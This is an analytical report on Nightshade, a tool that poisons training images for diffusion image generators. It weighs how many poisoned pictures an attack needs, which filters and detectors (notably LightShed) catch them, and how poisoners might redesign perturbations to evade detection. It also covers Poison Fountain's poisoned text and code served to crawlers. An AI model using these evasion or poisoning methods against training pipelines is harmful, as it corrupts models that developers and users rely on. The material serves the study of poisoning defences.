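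The models in the published tests had similar feature extractors. Every version of Stable Diffusion 1 has the same extractor. Stable Diffusion 2 kept one extractor across its versions and changed only the decoder. Stable Diffusion XL has a retrained extractor with the same design, so using poison made with Stable Diffusion 2 against XL was a fairly easy test of whether the poison transfers between models.

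Newer open models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, both released in 2024, use extractors that keep 16 numbers for each position in the grid, while the older ones kept 4. Companies with closed models generally don't disclose which extractors they use. Poison made with an older version of Stable Diffusion may still work on some of these models, as it did on DeepFloyd, but the success rates on older models are only weak evidence that it will.

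A company that changes its extractor normally also has to retrain the denoiser, because the old denoiser has learned to work with the old latents. Existing poison therefore stays relevant as long as the company keeps updating the same base model. When the company moves to a new generation of model, much of that poison could weaken all at once, and owners can't do much about pictures that are already online.

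### Removing images compared with adding poison

A study published in August 2026 seems to suggest that no single artist can affect a large model. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford asked how a generated picture would change if one image, or all of one artist's work, had been missing from the training data. They found that each such removal matters less as the training data grows, an effect they call attribution decay.

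The direct way to test this is to remove an image, retrain the model and generate a picture from the same random noise. Repeating this for every image would require thousands of models. Dai and Gifford instead combined several smaller diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove an artist, they switched off every component that had trained on that artist's work. They divided the data so that, for any other artist, at least one remaining component had trained on that artist's work. The number of components needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of artists, which made the study feasible.

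They built 24 of these combined models, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. For each generated picture, they measured the largest change that any single removal from the training set could cause. That change shrank as the training set grew, whether they removed single images, all photos of one person or all works by one artist.

In one example, a model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match in the data was a 15th-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed all of Campin's work, the picture changed considerably. For a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's work barely changed the picture.

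Two checks make the result more convincing. Dai and Gifford also found the effect when they retrained 1,282 small models directly, which means their averaging method didn't create it. The effect persisted when they removed the same fraction of the data each time, about 1%, so the shrinking size of each removal isn't the whole explanation.

They conjecture that this happens because large datasets contain the same features many times, so other pictures can fill the gap when one artist's work is missing. Dai made a similar point in Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*. Asked whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without any of Hockney's work in its data, Dai called the scenario speculative but said the model could if traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the data.

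Removing clean pictures affects a model differently from adding poisoned ones. If a company removes 100 ordinary pictures of dogs, the model can still learn the same thing from thousands of others. But 100 added pictures that tie the word "dog" to the latents of cats aren't redundant in the same way, because the model is unlikely to learn that link from anything else in the data. The study therefore doesn't contradict the Nightshade results, and it didn't test poison of any kind.

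The study is more relevant to an artist acting alone. Poisoned pictures that all push "dragon" towards the same concept are redundant, so a campaign of 12,500 pictures should have almost the same effect if one artist withdraws 30 of them. The study also suggests that poisoning one's own pictures won't remove a style from a model if clean copies and imitations are still online.

The evidence is itself limited by scale. The largest training set in the study was nearly 3,700 times smaller than LAION-Aesthetic, and only two of the 24 models were used to test the removal of whole artists. Dai and Gifford also note that commercial models reproduce a training image almost exactly at a rate of around one in a million, and such an output may well depend on a single picture.

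The removal experiments tested only one image, person or artist at a time, so they provide little evidence about larger groups. *GUDA*, a method presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, briefly trains the finished model further, instead of retraining it from scratch, to estimate what a whole group of training images contributed. Researchers could use either approach to study Nightshade by treating all the poisoned pictures as one group and comparing the model's output with and without them.

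## Tests of detection and filtering by the trainer

The estimates so far assume that the company doesn't filter out poisoned images. If a filter catches a share r of them, the poisoner has to post 1/(1 − r) times as many to get the same number through. A filter that catches half only doubles the number needed, but one that catches 99.98% multiplies it by 5,000, which would raise the estimate for "dragon" from 12,500 pictures to 62.5 million.

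In published tests, the share of Nightshade images caught has depended on the kind of filter. Shan and colleagues tried general methods for finding bad training data, and none caught half of the Nightshade images. Foerster and colleagues trained a detector on Nightshade's own output, and it caught nearly all Nightshade images.

### Filters that look for unusual data

Shan and colleagues made 300 poisoned images for each concept and tested the filters on two models, one trained from scratch and one updated. They assumed the company knew how Nightshade works and had the open model the poisoner used.

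One filter uses the training loss, the denoiser's error in predicting the noise in a latent. If a clean model receives the caption "a photo of a dog" with the latent of a cat, its prediction should be worse than for a matching pair. The trainer can run its existing model over the new data and discard the pairs with the highest loss.

This filter caught 47% of the poisoned images, or 141 of the 300, at a setting that also discarded 10% of clean images. It lowered the attack success rate by less than 5 points. The remaining 159 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work, since 100 had already made 85% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures wrong in the single-concept tests. Even 50 gave success rates of 70 to 80%, and the filter would have to catch 83% of the 300 to leave that few.

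The filter does poorly because much clean web data, such as a blurred scan or a dog photo captioned "best friends at the lake", also has a high loss. The poison may also have a lower loss than expected. Its latents resemble those of typical cat images, and when the noise is light, the denoiser can denoise such images well whatever the caption says.

Shan and colleagues also report a precision of 73%, meaning that 73% of flagged images were poisoned. This figure is a poor guide to real use, because precision depends on how common poison is in the data. A filter that catches 47% of poison and flags 10% of clean images reaches 73% precision only if more than a third of the test images are poisoned. In a dataset of 600 million images that includes 12,500 poisoned images of dragons, the same filter would flag about 5,900 poisoned images and 60 million clean ones, so only about one in 10,000 flagged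 images would be poisoned.

Another filter discards the pairs with the lowest CLIP scores, as dataset builders already do. It worked well against dirty-label poison, catching 89% of the poisoned images with 91% precision. Only 33 of 300 mismatched pairs would survive, far fewer than a dirty-label attack needs. The filter caught 47% of Nightshade images with 63% precision, again discarding 10% of clean images, and reduced the attack success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

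This is the clearest evidence that hiding the mismatch in the pixels is worth the poisoner's effort. The alteration's effect on the feature extractor carries over only weakly to CLIP. Some of it does carry over, since the filter caught 47% of the poison while discarding a smaller share of the clean images. If CLIP's scores contained no sign of the poison, the two shares would be equal.

Ding and colleagues found the CLIP filter even less useful. In their data, removing the lowest-scoring half of the clean-label poison also removed 21% of the clean images. They also examined loss filtering, but calculated a proxy, alignment difficulty, instead of measuring the loss. They argued that a pair with high alignment difficulty should have a high loss, then showed that the structure part of alignment difficulty was distributed almost identically for clean and poisoned pairs. This is weaker evidence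 than measuring the loss, because they calculated the proxy from CLIP's output, which Nightshade barely changes.

They suggest that a company could look for a very different score that separates the two groups better. Such a score might come from the company's own feature extractor. A classifier trained to name objects from the extractor's latents rather than the pixels might label the altered dog a cat, exposing the mismatch with the caption. A related method from 2023, IMPRESS, searches for an image that is similar to the Glazed one but changes little when the generator's own networks compress and decode it. According to Martin and colleagues, this partly removes Glaze's changes.

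### Counting concepts and comparing gradients

A company could also watch for a sudden rise in the number of images of one concept. Shan and colleagues tested whether such a rise would stand out from ordinary variation. They compared pairs of random, unpoisoned samples of 500,000 images each from LAION-5B and found that about 19% of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisoned images changed the frequency by less than 30% for 91% of the poisoned concepts, so most would not stand out. Real data varies even more, since a new film or news story can multiply the images of something within weeks.

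This result depends heavily on the size of the dataset. If 300 extra images raise a concept's frequency by less than 30%, the dataset must already contain more than 1,000 clean images of that concept. A random update of 100,000 images would contain only about 104 related to "dragon", so adding 100 poisoned dragons would nearly double the count. Random sampling alone would rarely change that count by more than 20 or 30. A hundred poisoned images do the most damage in a small update, but simple counting is also most likely to reveal them there.

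The same check is nearly useless when a model is trained from scratch on 600 million images, because the 12,500 poisoned dragon images would add only 2% to the 624,000 related images. Even if the company saw a rise, it would know only which concept to examine, not which images to remove.

The last of these filters compares gradients, the changes that each image would make to the model's weights, and flags images whose changes are unlike the rest. It detected under 32% of the poison, leaving more than 204 of 300 poison images in the data. Nightshade's design may explain this. Its images are unusual compared with ordinary dog photos, but they all push the weights in a similar direction, so each image's changes resemble those of many others.

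| Filter and type of poison | Poisoned images caught | Left from 300 | Images to post for each one that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alignment, dirty-label | 89% | 33 | 9 |
| CLIP alignment, Nightshade | 47% | 159 | 1.9 |
| High loss, Nightshade | 47% | 159 | 1.9 |
| Gradient outliers, Nightshade | under 32% | more than 204 | under 1.5 |
| LightShed, Nightshade | 99.98% | about 0.06 on average | 5,000 |

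### A detector trained on Nightshade's own output

The last row comes from Foerster and colleagues, who presented their detector, LightShed, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Their method relies on the fact that anyone can download Nightshade. A company can run the program on as many clean pictures as it likes and keep both versions of each. It can then use thousands of these pairs, which differ only in the perturbation, to train a network to recognize the perturbation.

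Making the pairs takes little compute. Shan and colleagues measured 94 seconds per image on a 2018 graphics card. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would take about 11 days on one card, or a few hours on a hundred.

LightShed is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and builds an output from the compressed representation. Most autoencoders learn to reproduce the image, but LightShed learns to suppress the image's content and output only the perturbation. It should produce a faint map of Nightshade's changes from an altered dog photo and a nearly blank map from an untouched photo.

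To decide between the two, the software calculates the map's Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the map with the i-th brightness value. A completely blank map has only one value and an entropy of 0, and a map full of varied marks scores higher. LightShed flags the image if the entropy exceeds a threshold, which Martin and colleagues give as about 0.07.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. That rate suggests a test of at least about 4,000 images, because a single miss in a smaller set would give a lower figure. They also report that one trained model can recognize the perturbations of several tools, including Glaze. Martin and colleagues add that LightShed still worked after the images underwent moderate further processing, which platforms often apply to uploads.

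LightShed can also subtract the estimated perturbation from the picture, and Foerster and colleagues report that this effectively removes the poison. A company could then train on the picture instead of discarding it.

The LightShed project page offers the code only for research and by email request, and describes the work as a way to help artists get stronger tools. In a June 2025 statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster said that creatives needed to know they were still at risk. But a company with a machine-learning team doesn't need the original code, because the method is public and the main thing required to reproduce it is Nightshade itself.

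### Why the results differ so much

The two groups' results are compatible because they tested different kinds of detection. Shan and colleagues tested filters that detect the effects of poisoning, such as a high loss or a poor match between image and caption. Bad captions and odd photographs have the same effects, so strict filters would also discard a great deal of clean data. LightShed detects the perturbation itself, which ordinary pictures don't contain.

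The detector also had examples to learn from. Shan and colleagues assumed the company knew the method, but did not test a detector trained with that knowledge. Their results are a fair estimate for a company that makes no special effort against Nightshade, but a much weaker guide to one that does. A program that becomes well known among artists will presumably also become known to the people who assemble training data.

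The way Nightshade makes its pictures may be easier for a detector to exploit than the poison's consistency. Nightshade alters every picture with the same kind of search, against the same extractor and under the same limit on visible change. Two pictures of unrelated subjects can therefore carry similar marks, even if one is a dog moved towards a cat and the other is a hat moved towards a banana.

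### What the perturbation looks like to the detector

Martin and colleagues examined these marks in December 2025. They fed LightShed clean and protected versions of nine artworks and recorded how its layers responded. The responses to protected pictures were strongest in the early and middle layers, especially the third, where a small group of channels reacted across wide areas of the picture. Most channels in the fourth and fifth layers hardly reacted. So the detector seems to respond to a certain kind of texture and to rely little on what the picture shows.

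In a separate analysis of 42 other pictures, done without LightShed, Nightshade's changes extended into backgrounds more than Glaze's did. In one example, Nightshade also added more broad, gradual variation and a sharper rise in the finest detail, while Glaze raised the whole frequency spectrum more smoothly. These patterns suggest that a detector much simpler than LightShed might catch some Nightshade images, though the researchers did not build one.

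Another test examined which kinds of noise LightShed flags. Six types of noise were each shaped with six masks at eight strengths and laid over a clean picture, giving 288 overlays, or 48 for each type.

| Noise laid over the clean picture | Overlays flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 48 of 48 | 100% |
| From Nightshade | 45 of 48 | 93.8% |
| Plain random (Gaussian) | 37 of 48 | 77.1% |
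| From Glaze | 24 of 48 | 50.0% |
| Random, enlarged 2 times | 20 of 48 | 41.7% |
| Random, enlarged 4 times | 0 of 48 | 0% |

Martin and colleagues treat 93.8% as the detection rate for pictures protected with Nightshade. But the percentage matches 45 of 48 overlays, and no whole number out of nine artworks gives 93.8%. It therefore measures how often LightShed detects Nightshade's noise after someone has faded it, masked parts of it and moved it to another picture, and is not a failed attempt to reproduce the 99.98%. The rate is rather high for noise altered this much.

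The developers advise artists to run Nightshade first and then Glaze. This combination may protect against more kinds of misuse, but the top row shows that it was also the easiest to detect in this test.

The 77% for plain random noise deserves more attention than the study gives it. Such noise does not poison a model, and the map LightShed produced for it had a higher average entropy (2.418) than the one for Nightshade's noise (1.271). Film grain and low-light camera noise look somewhat similar to random noise. The test used one clean background picture and included some strong overlays, so it can't provide a false alarm rate for ordinary photographs, but it suggests that "no false alarms" may not hold for every kind of clean image on the web.

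### False alarms among 600 million images

At a false alarm rate of 10%, a company that screens 600 million clean images would discard 60 million. LAION-Aesthetic contains only about a quarter of LAION's English-captioned images, selected for their attractiveness, so a company could probably lose another tenth at random without much harm. But a filter that discards high-loss images tends to remove unusual ones, which Shan and colleagues argue help a model with rare subjects and difficult prompts.

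LightShed's result of no false alarms also needs some care at this scale. If a detector's true false alarm rate is q, the chance of seeing none in a test of n clean images is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

This chance falls to 5% when qn is about 3, so a perfect score on n images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/n. After a perfect score on 1,000 clean images, the rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 1.8 million images out of 600 million. After a perfect score on 4,000, it could still be 0.075%, or 450,000 images. The calculation also assumes that web images resemble those in the test, which is doubtful for grainy photographs and scans.

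Even the larger of these losses would matter little to a company. If a filter discarded 450,000 clean pictures along with 12,498 of the 12,500 poisoned pictures of dragons, fewer than 3% of the discarded pictures would be poisoned, but the training set would be nearly free of poison and less than 0.1% smaller. False positives matter more to someone who wants to identify which artists use Nightshade, or who relies on the flags as evidence.

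Computing power is unlikely to be much of an obstacle either. LightShed passes each image through a network once, while training also has to calculate how to adjust the weights and usually processes each image more than once. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU hours. Screening 600 million images would take as long only if each GPU handled about one image per second. At an assumed 100 images per second, it would take about 1,700 GPU hours, or roughly $7,000 at the same price per hour. At 10 per second, it would cost about $70,000. Screening the largest collections that Shan and colleagues describe, which contain billions of images, would cost up to eight or nine times as much.

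A company can reduce the work further by screening only what it collected after January 2024, when the Nightshade app came out. It could also use the detector only for small updates.

### Replacing the captions

Companies use vision-language models to write new captions for training images mainly because ALT text is often poor, but recaptioning could also defend against poisoning. It defeats dirty-label poison, since a model given an image of a cat captioned "a dog running in snow" will write a new caption about a cat.

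Shan and colleagues tested whether replacing the captions would defend against Nightshade, using BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, to write new ones before training. The attack success rate fell by less than 6 points on both models. Given an altered photo of a dog, BLIP usually still described a dog or something closely related, so the cat-like latent remained paired with a caption that named the poisoned concept. Shan and colleagues expected this result because captioning models are mostly built on models like CLIP.

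The captioner would neutralize the poison only if it made the same mistake as the feature extractor. If it captioned the altered dog photo as a cat, the caption would match the latent and the pair would do little harm. A more accurate captioner does not help here, because it will correctly describe a dog.

New captions may even help an artist whose title doesn't name the poisoned concept, because the captioning model could name it. But the artist loses control over the wording. For a picture of a dragon, the model might write "a winged reptile" or mainly describe the castle in the background.

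No published test seems to have tried a current vision-language model on Nightshade images. The BLIP result suggests that such a model would also recognize the object. Its longer captions could still weaken the poison by replacing the captions that Nightshade selected for being almost entirely about the poisoned concept.

### Repairing a damaged model or going back

If poison gets through and the company notices the damage, the company can try to repair the model by training it on clean images. Ding and colleagues tried this on a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had imploded after further training on 50,000 images, 20,000 of them clean-label poison. They measured accuracy as the share of generated pictures that matched their prompts according to CLIP.

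The damaged model scored 0.566, compared with 0.90 for the original. Training on 5,000 clean images raised the score to 0.660, and 10,000 raised it to 0.702, but 30,000 raised it only to 0.733. That was one and a half times the number of poisoned images, and it recovered only half of the lost score. Concepts that the researchers had poisoned directly recovered about as well as the others.

A company could use far more than 30,000 images, and the experiment doesn't rule out a full recovery at 300,000 or 3 million. But the shrinking gains make that seem less likely, and in the single-concept test described earlier, 200,000 clean images did little to undo the poison.

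Ding and colleagues recommend going back to the last version of the model saved before the poisoning, which immediately restores the original accuracy. Shan and colleagues also consider this option. Companies routinely save such versions during training.

Reverting to an earlier version of the model loses whatever the update was meant to add, and it doesn't make the scraped data usable. Running the same update again will cause the same damage unless the company first removes the poison or leaves out the batch that contained it. If the update is small, the company could divide the new data into ten parts, run a short update on each, and discard the parts that damage the model. This would be much more expensive for a model trained from scratch, where the last undamaged version may be only half-trained or may be the previous generation of the model.

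The company also has to notice the damage. A single corrupted concept can stay hidden until a customer asks for it, and by then the company may have run several more updates on top of the poisoned one. Checking the model's images of a few thousand common nouns before each release would catch most such cases with little effort, especially since poisoning one concept also affects related ones.

### If the poisoners change the method

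Foerster and colleagues trained LightShed using the tools that existed at the time. Nightshade's developers, or anyone else, could release a program that leaves different marks. The overlay test suggests that such a program could evade detection, since LightShed never flagged the random noise enlarged four times. Martin and colleagues attribute the misses to LightShed's training on perturbations like those of Glaze and Nightshade. They suggest that future tools make their changes less predictable and spread them over more frequencies.

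Nobody has shown that such changes would still poison a model. The enlarged noise escaped detection, but it doesn't move the extractor's output towards another concept, such as a cat. A poisoning perturbation has to do this while staying hard to see, which may leave little room for variety. When the overlays were faded to the lowest strength, LightShed flagged only 31% of them, averaged over all types of noise, but a fainter perturbation is presumably also a weaker poison.

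A more direct approach would be to add a third term to Nightshade's search that penalizes any change a detector would notice. The poisoner could train a copy of LightShed to serve as that detector. But a program meant for thousands of artists has to be public, so the company can download each new version, make new pairs of clean and poisoned images, and retrain its own detector, which it can keep private. It has not had to do this so far because the Nightshade app has had no substantial update since its release.

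A company can also store the images it scrapes today and screen them in two years with a better detector, but the stored copies will still have the perturbation that the owner's software made today. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes*, a paper from February 2026, makes this point about protective perturbations in general: the owner "has only one chance to protect the images".

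New poison can still do damage if a company trains on it before a detector can recognize it. Later detection matters less to owners who consider a picture protected once the company discards it. Owners who want their poison to keep working can replace the files on their own sites each time a new tool comes out, but not the copies in a company's storage, in public web archives or on the pages of people who reposted them.

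## Observations of artists, companies and deployed models

Artists have been able to use Nightshade since January 2024. If it had badly damaged a popular image generator, users would probably have noticed by now. Smaller effects, such as an abandoned update or a week of engineering work on a filter, could have gone unnoticed outside the company. The public record is therefore much better evidence of demand for the tool than of its effect on any model.

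### Downloads

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days, project leader Ben Zhao told VentureBeat by email. Demand overwhelmed the university's servers, and the team had to add download links elsewhere. Artnet News also reported the number, but took it from the same source. Glaze, the group's earlier tool, had reached 2.2 million downloads by then.

Later download totals mostly combine Glaze and Nightshade. The LightShed project page gives a combined total of more than 8.8 million, citing a Forbes article from 3 April 2025. In a talk described in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao said that Glaze alone had five million downloads in its first 21 months, which would have ended around December 2024. The undated article gives a later count of almost seven million. If Glaze accounted for five to seven million of the combined total, Nightshade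 had roughly two to four million downloads by spring 2025.

There doesn't seem to be a public download total for 2026. In November, the Glaze Project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, didn't list a download count for Glaze or Nightshade.

### From a download to a poisoned image

The number of downloads is a poor guide to the number of users. An artist might download the program for a PC, then for a Mac, and again after a bug fix. Reporters, curious people and any companies that want examples for training a detector also add to the count. Zhao's team had not checked which countries the downloads came from.

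The developers probably can't count the altered images. Glaze runs on the artist's computer and, according to the Glaze Project, contacts the project's servers only to check for updates. Nightshade also runs on the artist's computer, so the same is presumably true of it.

When an artist posts an altered picture online, the platform may weaken the alteration. Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, in *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, tested Glaze 2.1 against image processing common on social media platforms, including JPEG compression and scaling, and found significant vulnerabilities. Glaze is a different program, so these results don't measure how much Nightshade's poison would weaken. But both programs depend on small changes to pixels, so Nightshade is unlikely to be immune.

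The download figures don't establish whether enough altered pictures are online to corrupt a model. A rough extrapolation from the laboratory tests suggests that it might take about 12,500 altered pictures of dragons to corrupt "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on 600 million images. If 250,000 people each posted ten altered pictures, only one in 200 of those 2.5 million pictures would have to be a dragon, which seems possible given how many fantasy illustrators use these tools. If only one download in 50 led to anyone posting, there would be 50,000 altered pictures, and one in four would have to be a dragon. Both assumptions are compatible with the known downloads, and neither allows for pictures that crawlers miss or filters discard.

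Online discussion is another imperfect measure of adoption. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. They used a language model to find posts that discussed a concrete action against AI. Nightshade came up in 465 of these posts, more than any other tool, and Glaze came up in 446. Of the Nightshade posts, 434 were in communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, and only 31 were in the much larger general communities. Interest in the tool seems to be intense within a fairly small group.

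A study of anti-AI communities found 544 posts about altering images, poisoning data or trapping crawlers. About 31% of the posts urged people to use such tools, 7.5% explained how, and most of the rest only discussed them. The study did not cover other places where artists meet, such as Discord.

### Whether any deployed model has suffered

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a commercial or open model damaged by Nightshade images that its developer scraped from the web.

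Some people who train models have reported that protective alterations to images can be removed or don't work. Zhang and colleagues found 31 posts in the pro-AI and mixed communities about removing or bypassing these alterations, or training on altered images. Fourteen described a tool or code for removing the alteration, or a training test in which the alteration failed. The posts are weak evidence about Nightshade because they also cover Glaze and similar tools, and a hobbyist's test is likely to be small-scale fine-tuning, which Nightshade wasn't designed to affect.

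The lack of a documented case is evidence that Nightshade has not severely damaged a released model, since customers would have complained if a model failed on a third of ordinary prompts. In March 2025, more than a year after Nightshade's release, OpenAI introduced an image mode for ChatGPT that could imitate the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, so any poison in OpenAI's data did not prevent that. However, most pictures in that style presumably come from the studio's films and their fans, few of whom would have had a reason to run Nightshade.

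The absence of reported damage to deployed models is much weaker evidence about subtle effects than about obvious ones. As Zhang and colleagues point out, operators of commercial crawlers, including AI companies, don't publish what they fetch or store. A company has little reason to announce that it threw away a training run, and if a filter removed the poison beforehand, there would be no damage to find. A successful attack on one concept could also pass for an ordinary error, since image generators make plenty of mistakes without poison. An outsider would need the training data, or at least a version of the model trained without the poisoned images, to trace a wrong picture back to Nightshade. It is also possible that too few poisoned images have reached any one model to matter.

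Researchers could run a detector such as LightShed on open datasets of images collected since January 2024 and count how many it flags, though they would have to check for false alarms by hand. This would replace guesswork about downloads with an estimate of how much poison a scraper collects, but it wouldn't reveal any damage to models. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for text but left out image tools, partly because testing them requires a separate training pipeline.

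### What companies have said and done

In January 2024, Zhao told VentureBeat that the team had not heard directly from OpenAI, Midjourney, Stability AI or other makers of image generators, and did not expect to. The companies have said little about Nightshade in public since then. Neither they nor Google or Meta seem to have cited poisoning as the reason for any change in how they scrape or license images.

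AI companies have made other changes that copyright owners wanted. After Ghibli-style pictures spread, OpenAI announced safeguards that block some requests for the styles of living artists. These safeguards don't affect which pictures OpenAI trains on, and they followed a public argument about copying, not damage to a model. Google and OpenAI have also backed the shared opt-out signal for AI training, but there is no sign that poisoning prompted this either.

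Licensing has grown too, mostly for text. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular websites removed their robots.txt restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Some of the deals require ChatGPT to link to the publisher's pages when it uses their content, which brings the publisher visitors. Liu and colleagues don't connect the removals or the deals with poisoning. Individual illustrators have little reason to expect similar deals, because these publishers control dozens of popular sites and have more bargaining power.

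TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reported in August 2026 that AI companies filter, clean and review their data long before training. That is true in general, but no major developer appears to have disclosed a filter aimed at Nightshade. This is little evidence of whether such filters exist, because a company that had one would have good reason to keep it secret. Publishing a detector would help people design a new version of the poison that evades it.

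### Why artists use or avoid these tools

Most of the survey evidence concerns Glaze. The original study of that program, *Glaze* (2023), included 1,156 artists. More than 92% thought the visible changes were small enough not to spoil the value of their art, and more than 88% said they would like to use the program on their own work. Artists who say they would like to use a tool may not actually use it. Glaze is also meant to protect the artist's own style, while Nightshade benefits the artist less directly, because the damage it does to a model helps everyone whose work might be scraped.

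Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists. Of these, 169 (83%) had taken some action in response to AI-generated art, and 71% of those 169 used Glaze, which is about 120 people, or 59% of everyone surveyed. Others posted less work or uploaded it at a lower resolution. Some mentioned Nightshade, but the researchers don't report how many. The 59% is probably well above the rate among artists in general, because the researchers recruited through artists' own networks and asked participants to pass the survey on, which tends to reach people who already care about the issue. Two of the researchers had also helped build Glaze.

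Artists' fear for their income is a strong motive. In the same survey, more than 79% of the artists expected AI-generated art to affect their job security at least moderately, and more than 54% expected a significant or severe effect on their careers. Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers, told Scientific American that several would-be clients had left the waiting list and used AI-generated images instead, often ones that resembled Zakuga's style.

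Hardware keeps some artists from using the tools. After releasing Glaze, its developers learned that many artists work mainly on mobile devices and that few have a powerful computer with a GPU. In August 2023 they launched WebGlaze, a free service that runs Glaze on rented servers, so artists need only a browser. Nightshade is an app for Windows and Mac, so someone who draws on a tablet would have to move every picture to a computer first.

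The processing time and visible changes also put off some artists, though apparently not the most committed. When the developers warned against posting images treated with Nightshade alone, artists replied, by Zhao's account, that they would run both Glaze and Nightshade and accept the extra time and more visible changes. Zhao was describing people already keen on the tools. There is little evidence about artists who tried Nightshade once and stopped using it because they disliked its effect on flat areas of color.

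Some artists also doubt that the tools work, and the developers have acknowledged the limits. In July 2024, Shan called the tools "far from future-proof" in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* and compared them to firewalls, which people still use although attackers can get around them. Zhang and colleagues found some skepticism in 46% of the Reddit threads that announced a tool's release in anti-AI communities. In pro-AI communities, 14 of the 63 posts about altering images, poisoning data or trapping crawlers criticized the tools. Six questioned whether the tools worked, and none objected to their use in principle.

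Despite widespread distrust of AI companies, 47% of the artists surveyed by Liu and colleagues were interested in using robots.txt or already did. The researchers suggest that artists may see an imperfect measure as a necessary step. The same could be true of Nightshade, especially for artists who use it as a form of protest. An April article in Stuff (2026) presented data poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience and compared it with workers' sabotage, such as hotel staff putting salt in the sugar bowls. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, places data poisoning alongside "data strikes", in which people delete or withhold their work. Some fan-fiction writers have taken their stories offline, and others wrote sexually explicit ones to spoil the data.

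For someone with this motive, a poisoned picture can be worth posting even if it never changes a model. Adoption is therefore a poor guide to effectiveness, and evidence against the tool, such as the LightShed results, may reduce its use less than one would expect.

### Poison Fountain and the wider practice in 2026

Poisoning has since spread well beyond pictures. In *This free font "poisons" AI*, Foley (July 2026) reported on ShieldFont, a free typeface meant to pollute unauthorized AI training. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it as fact. The error probably involved no training, though it is sometimes taken as proof that poisoning works. Search summaries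 generally draw on pages retrieved when the question is asked, so a false page can cause an error within days, and the error goes away once the page drops out of the results. Nightshade has to change a model's weights, which is much harder.

Poison Fountain is closer to Nightshade because it also targets training. It is a web service that generates faulty text and computer code. Site owners can hide links to it in their pages or configure their servers to send crawlers its output instead of the requested page. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, and it drew press attention in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, relays a project insider's claim to the news site The Register that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. According to SC Media, the project was inspired by research showing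 that small amounts of bad data can damage a model.

Nightshade and Poison Fountain both rely on material that looks normal enough for a company to train on, and both exploit the fact that companies collect more data than people can check, but their aims are quite different. Nightshade's developers wrote on their project page, quoted by VentureBeat, that they wanted to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing became a viable alternative. A company can avoid the harm by paying for images or leaving them alone. Poison Fountain's website describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and states, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", an aim that no license would satisfy. The service also returns generated text when a crawler requests its robots.txt file, so a crawler that checks for rules there finds none.

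A Nightshade user alters their own art, so human visitors see the flaws, while a site owner who uses Poison Fountain leaves the real pages unchanged and sends crawlers something else. Poison Fountain can also improve without any work by the site owner, whereas a Nightshade picture keeps the perturbation it had when it was posted. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect immediately on every site that used the feed.

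There is better field evidence on Poison Fountain than on Nightshade. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of Poison Fountain's responses in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About 68% contained at least one defect, such as a made-up fact or broken logic. They then ran the code through the public filters used to prepare data for StarCoder2, an open code model. These filters check whether code is well formed, and the Poison Fountain code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. The pass rate for text ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three sets of filters.

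The code result would apply to Poison Fountain only if someone first uploaded its faulty code to a site like GitHub, because StarCoder2's data comes from code repositories and Poison Fountain serves web pages. At least one other tool, Slopinator, automates the upload.

Much less of the material has turned up in actual crawls. Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 held just 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed, and Common Crawl had no record of the one independent site the researchers knew was using the service. Nepenthes, a program from January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Its creator told 404 Media that trapped crawlers waste resources "spinning around doing nothing helpful". Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, and found one page from the maze.

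Commercial crawlers may have collected far more of this output, and an archive of a sample of the web will miss most small sites. The researchers did not train a model on any of the output, so its effect is unknown. But their search shows that a popular idea can have little presence in training data. The Poison Fountain community on Reddit had 306 threads by June, and its developer had written more than half of the posts.

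## Whether poisoning deters scraping or only adds cost

Nightshade's developers say they want to change what companies pay for data, not to break models. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes their project page, where they describe a "small incremental price on each piece of data scraped" without permission. Their plan to make licensing more attractive than scraping could fail even if the poison works, because a company that can avoid the damage cheaply is still better off scraping.

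### How a company can respond

A company that expects poison in its data can stop scraping and perhaps buy licenses instead. It can also keep scraping and either discard the poisoned images it finds or clean them and train on them.

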